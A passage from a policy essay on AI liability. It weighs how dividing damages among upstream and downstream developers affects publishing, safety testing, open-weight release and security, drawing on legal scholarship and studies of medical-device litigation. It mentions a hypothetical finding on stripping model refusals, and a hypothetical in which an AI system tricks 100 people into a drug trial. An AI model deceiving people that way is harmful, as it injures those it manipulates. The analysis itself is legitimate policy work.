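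If only the last developer is liable, A and B have no financial reason to hold anything back, and they have a reason to leave the risky final step to someone else. A rich company that wanted to profit from a dangerous product could supply the model and let a company with few assets do the last round of fine-tuning.

### Publishing, and the benefits that others keep

The main economic argument against making A pay for the harm is that its paper helps people who never pay A for it. Suppose the paper brings A $1 billion in recruits and reputation, is worth $3 billion to everyone else, and causes an expected $2 billion of harm. Publishing leaves society $2 billion better off. But if A has to pay for all the harm, it loses $1 billion by publishing, so it keeps the paper secret.

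Economists have found large uncaptured benefits from research in general. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of American firms' research spending, and found that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed*, extended the data by 15 years, to 2015. Spillovers had hardly changed since the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns on an extra dollar of research had risen from 3 to 4, which is also the ratio for the invented paper above.

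Other estimates vary widely. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy, 2025) compares a thought experiment by Jones and Summers, which gives an average social return of 67 per cent, with a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which estimates a return of 140 to 210 per cent on public research outside defence. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the social value of £1 of research at between £5 and £20.

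These figures only partly support the argument. They measure the return to doing research, which A would probably continue even if it stopped publishing. Rivals also learn from a firm's products and departing employees, as several laboratories did with reasoning models, so secrecy would remove only some of the benefit. And a study of firms' performance cannot measure the harm from a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

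Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that AI development benefits outsiders but thinks governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. He considers exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause a poorly targeted subsidy, justified only if liability would prevent more benefit than harm and no more precise tool is available. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change particular decisions. If a user asks a model for code that could help an attacker, a developer that is strictly liable for misuse will want the model to refuse, however large the developer's subsidy. Only a subsidy for that ability in those circumstances would help, and he doubts that any agency could run such a scheme.

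His objection is strong for a chatbot's millions of answers but weaker for publishing. Publishing a paper is a single event that a funder can examine, so a prize of $1 billion or more for the paper in the example would make A willing to publish it. The funder would have to judge what the paper was worth, but a court deciding whether publication was careless would have to make a similar judgment.

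Some findings are mostly hazardous, and liability rightly discourages publishing them. Suppose A found a cheap way to strip the refusals from any model, and publishing it would be worth $0.2 billion to honest researchers but cause $2 billion of expected harm. The average return on research is a poor basis for deciding whether A should publish it. A good rule would discourage this paper but not the first one, which requires someone to weigh their benefits. Judges in negligence cases can do so. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act gives them no way to, because none of its three factors for dividing the loss concerns benefits. Its exemption for accredited universities depends on who publishes, so a university's paper on stripping refusals would be exempt while A's useful paper might not be.

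### Safety research

Safety research could create liability under a rule based on contributions to capability. Researchers developed the technique of training models on human ratings partly to make them behave as people want, and the same technique made chatbots good enough to sell. A court tracing how a dangerous model became useful could fairly count that technique as a contribution. A firm that expected this would be as hesitant about safety research as about any other research.

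The market rule gives every large seller a reason to give away methods that only reduce danger, even to its rivals. Suppose D publishes a way to make refusals harder to remove, C adopts it, and the yearly risk falls from 10 to 7 per cent. D saves $0.75 billion a year, a quarter of the total saving, and A saves $1.5 billion. This is probably the best argument for market shares, and it doesn't depend on who caused the harm.

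Under the contribution rule, D owes nothing whether or not it publishes, so it gains nothing by publishing. The Shapley formula would in principle reward D. If D's method lowers the risk only when A's, B's and C's work all come together, the four firms split the 3-point reduction equally, and D's share is −0.75 points out of 7. On a $100 billion loss, the other three would owe D $10.7 billion. But no court would order anyone to pay a firm for making a disaster less likely.

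Liability may do the most harm to a firm's research on its own models. Ramakrishnan notes that a company that tests for a danger and records the results creates evidence that its model can cause the harm and that the company knew. Evidence that it knew can bring punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment. Strict liability would not solve this. It removes the need to prove carelessness, but punitive damages would remain, and evidence of causation would hurt the company even more. Makers of drugs and cars are also tempted to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable check on AI developers.

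Testing does have some value in court. According to Ramakrishnan, every AI developer sued over a model's dangerous behaviour has replied that it took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, cited its pre-release tests when it was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to its chatbot. Strict liability would remove that defence, so a firm would still face the disadvantages of having tested but lose the main legal advantage.

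Medical devices give a rough measure of how much public safety data affects lawsuits. The FDA usually publishes reports of injuries linked to devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept reports on 100 product categories in a separate, non-public database. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, compared the two databases and found that public access to the reports significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Presumably access made lawsuits more likely, which would give companies a reason to keep test results private where the law allowed it.

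The federal RISE Act, a separate bill from New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits in return for disclosing their training data and evaluation methods. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* notes that a company could still accept liability and keep its secrets. Unless disclosure is compulsory, the firms with the most alarming test results have the most reason to choose secrecy.

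The rule would also affect whether firms keep records of where a model's abilities came from. Under the contribution rule, C pays less if it can show how much it took from A and B, so it has a reason to keep training files that it might otherwise delete. A has a reason not to keep its logs, because victims could use them against it. If liability is divided by market share, or if only C pays, neither A nor C gains anything in court from keeping such records.

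### Open release

To illustrate Ramakrishnan's point about tracing, suppose a firm can either sell access to a model it runs on its own machines, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack, or release the weights, with a 3 per cent yearly chance. If it sells access, its logs would let victims prove which model the attacker used in 90 per cent of cases. If it releases the weights, they could prove it in only 20 per cent.

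| Release | Expected harm a year | Chance that victims can prove it | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with logs | $1 billion | 90% | $0.9 billion |
| Open weights | $3 billion | 20% | $0.6 billion |

The open release does three times the harm but costs the firm a third less. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive to choose the open release under both negligence and strict liability. Negligence partly offsets it, because victims who trace the model can argue that the firm was careless to choose the riskier release. Under strict liability, a firm that loses in court pays the same whichever way it released the model.

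The ARCH Act's five-year window would not correct this by itself, because it only sets how long B is responsible, and the victims' difficulty is proving that B's model was involved at all. The clause's coverage of derived models would help, since victims would only have to show that the attacker used some version of B's model. If that doubled their chance of proof to 40 per cent, B's expected bill would rise to $1.2 billion and open release would no longer be the cheaper option. The clause would not help victims when the attacker leaves no trace of any model.

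The wording may even favour open release. A developer that keeps its model closed is strictly liable under the Act for all the catastrophic harm the model causes. The only time limit is that victims must sue within six years of discovering the injury. If courts read the open-weight clause as replacing that general rule, a firm would gain both the five-year limit and the limit to foreseeable harm by publishing its weights.

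A five-year window makes sense in one respect. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so an attacker in year 7 would probably have better models to choose from than one that B released in year 2. An attacker could therefore have done most of the harm that occurs after the window closes with a newer model instead. But a release that remains the best at a particular skill could enable unique damage for longer than five years, and a fixed window doesn't account for that.

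Open release also has benefits that a window does not account for. Ramakrishnan lists independent safety research, privacy and less concentration of power in a few companies. He suggests that once many models can find and exploit software flaws, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, though he treats this as an open empirical question. If he is right, the same release could be careless in one year and useful two years later, and only a rule based on reasonableness would let a court consider that.

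Some effects of open release fall outside all three rules. Before Meta released Llama 4, Weil imagined terrorists using a modified version of it to build a biological weapon, and thought Meta could plausibly be liable. He then imagined Chinese laboratories learning enough from Llama 4 to catch up, OpenAI hurrying in response, and OpenAI's next model causing harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, even though its release was one of the causes. Weil concludes that open release may need direct regulation. He also concedes that liability in one country does little about developers in another. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, and an American judgment against their makers might be impossible to collect, so a strict rule could reduce American releases without ending the supply of open weights.

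### When lawsuits reached the suppliers

The closest evidence on holding earlier firms liable comes from suppliers of raw materials for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, which contained a DuPont polymer. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

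DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other big suppliers also left the market. About 60 per cent of suppliers surveyed at the time said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed. After 1990 implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This suggests that the lack of materials caused the decline. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall significantly, so the loss of innovation fell on their customers.

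Their simple model of the supplier's choice shows why. Suppose the benefit that implant makers get from the material, after their own development costs, varies evenly from 0 to 1, and the supplier expects to lose *l* in lawsuits on each unit. With negligible production costs, its best price and its sales are:

price = (1 + *l*) ÷ 2

sales = (1 − *l*) ÷ 2

With no lawsuits, the price is 0.5 and half the possible customers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price is 0.75 and only a quarter buy. When *l* reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving, because implants are a tiny part of its business.

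A is in DuPont's position when it sells answers to small companies. If a contribution rule made A pay for what customers did with those answers, A could raise its prices, check customers more closely, or stop selling to anyone working in biology or computer security, including those working on defence. B is worse off because it gives its weights away and has no price to raise. Even a modest expected bill could end its releases. Both predictions go beyond what Galasso and Luo measured.

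In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually after another four or five years, though Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis only illustrative. They estimate that the absence of the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

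DuPont's polymer was an ordinary material with many uses, and the danger came from what Vitek made of it. The comparison with AI is weaker if B's weights could already carry out an attack before C changed them. In that case, the public might want B to be scared out of the market.

Liability has encouraged innovation in some other settings. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. A likely reason is that fear of lawsuits increases demand for safer devices, which encourages people to invent them. The first study shows only a correlation, and neither involved lawsuits reaching back to a supplier.

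### Paying for what somebody took

Making A pay for harm from stolen or harvested abilities can improve its security, but the effect depends on the size of its share. Suppose A could spend $200 million a year on defences that cut the yearly chance of a serious theft from 10 to 4 per cent. Each theft would cost A's own business $1 billion and add $5 billion of expected harm to the public. On average, the defences would save the public $300 million a year and A $60 million.

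| Rule | A's yearly saving from the defences | Does A buy them for $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Last developer only | $60 million | No |
| Cumulative contribution, with A's share at 21.7% | $125 million | No |
| Present market share, with A's share at 50% | $210 million | Just |
| A pays for all the harm | $360 million | Yes |

Dividing the loss gives each developer less reason to prevent it. A court could restore that incentive by making A pay more when its security was careless, in line with the duty recognised in the anthrax case.

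After A buys the defences, a 4 per cent chance of theft remains, with $200 million a year of expected harm. Under negligence A would not pay for that harm, because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability it would, even if the thief was a foreign intelligence service that no company could have stopped. In that case the charge would punish a victim without improving security. Weil, who favours strict liability, doubts that AI companies can defend themselves against states, and suggests binding security rules combined with direct help from the government.

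Liability might still persuade A not to train a model that it cannot guard. Weil thinks only strict liability does this, because negligence depends on how carefully a firm carries out an activity, not on whether it should carry it out at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling, *Lance v. Wyeth*, that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that keeping very dangerous weights on weakly protected computers was careless from the start. Ramakrishnan's argument seems right in principle, but a court would have to be confident enough to tell a company that it should not have built its main product.

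Making A liable for harm that follows from thefts of its work might also lead it to keep quiet about them, and other developers could then miss warnings they need. If Anthropic had expected to owe a share of the damages for any harm that the three Chinese laboratories' models later did, its lawyers would have had good reason to stop it from publicly accusing the laboratories of harvesting Claude's answers. A legislature could avoid this by reducing the share owed by a firm that promptly reports a theft and closes the accounts involved.

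### The firm that acts last

C chose the final training, tested or failed to test the finished model, and decided how to release it. It could also have changed the model a great deal at little cost. Williams and colleagues cite a review of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores more than using five times as much training computation would have.

Making earlier developers share the loss weakens C's reason to be careful. Suppose C's model has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a $4 billion loss, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the public's expected loss by $200 million a year. If C alone is liable, it saves the full $200 million and buys the safeguard. If C bears 46.7 per cent of the loss, it saves $93 million and doesn't buy it. If C's liability is based on a 15 per cent market share, it saves $30 million.

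The argument mostly doesn't apply to a catastrophe, because C has only $5 billion. A loss would use up all of that if it exceeded $5 billion with C alone liable, about $11 billion under the contribution rule, or about $33 billion under the market rule. A $100 billion loss therefore costs C $5 billion in every case. Halving the chance of that loss would save C $250 million a year and the public $5 billion, so C would turn down a $300 million safeguard whichever rule applied. Making A and B liable as well doesn't weaken C's incentives here, and it gives two firms with more to lose a reason to care what C does.

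Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a firm could not pay for the harm, because spending on safety gives it a chance of owing nothing. In his example, a developer with $5 billion of assets, like C, faces a possible $200 billion loss and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the consequences of each in millions of dollars, counting the programme's cost and the expected loss.

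| Programme (cost, remaining risk) | Total cost to everyone | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost if courts require the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0, 2%) | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic (10, 1%) | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced (50, 0.5%) | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive (200, 0.1%) | 400 | 205 | 200 |

Under strict liability the firm chooses the basic programme. Under negligence it moves up to the advanced one, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can do better. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which is best for the public, complying would cost the firm $200 million and not complying would cost it $60 million, so it would go back to the basic one. A firm has no financial reason to meet a standard that costs more than it stands to lose by falling short. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds another reason for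 doubt, which is that managers tend to put extreme risks out of their minds instead of paying to reduce them.

For ordinary losses, evidence from medical devices suggests that suing the maker improves safety. The 2024 study by Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, through 37 large groups of lawsuits with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies. During the suits, which usually lasted about seven years, the companies sued introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products in the affected categories. Other companies in those categories also introduced fewer, but the drop was smaller. Patenting did not fall, new products recovered soon after the suits ended, and products introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe injury reports. These were large firms that the FDA already supervised and that could pay what courts ordered, so the results may not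 apply to a firm like C.

Weil proposes two ways to make a firm take account of losses it could not pay. One is to add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial and causes each of them $100,000 in harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected catastrophic loss would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Current law usually allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and courts resist awards so far above the actual harm. The method would also fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

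His other proposal is compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion loss would have to charge C at least C's expected share of it. If only the last developer is liable, that is $10 billion a year, twice what C owns, so C could not release the model until it had cut the risk. Under the contribution rule the premium would be about $4.7 billion, nearly everything C has. Under the market rule it would be $1.5 billion, and C could release the model if the model earned more than that.
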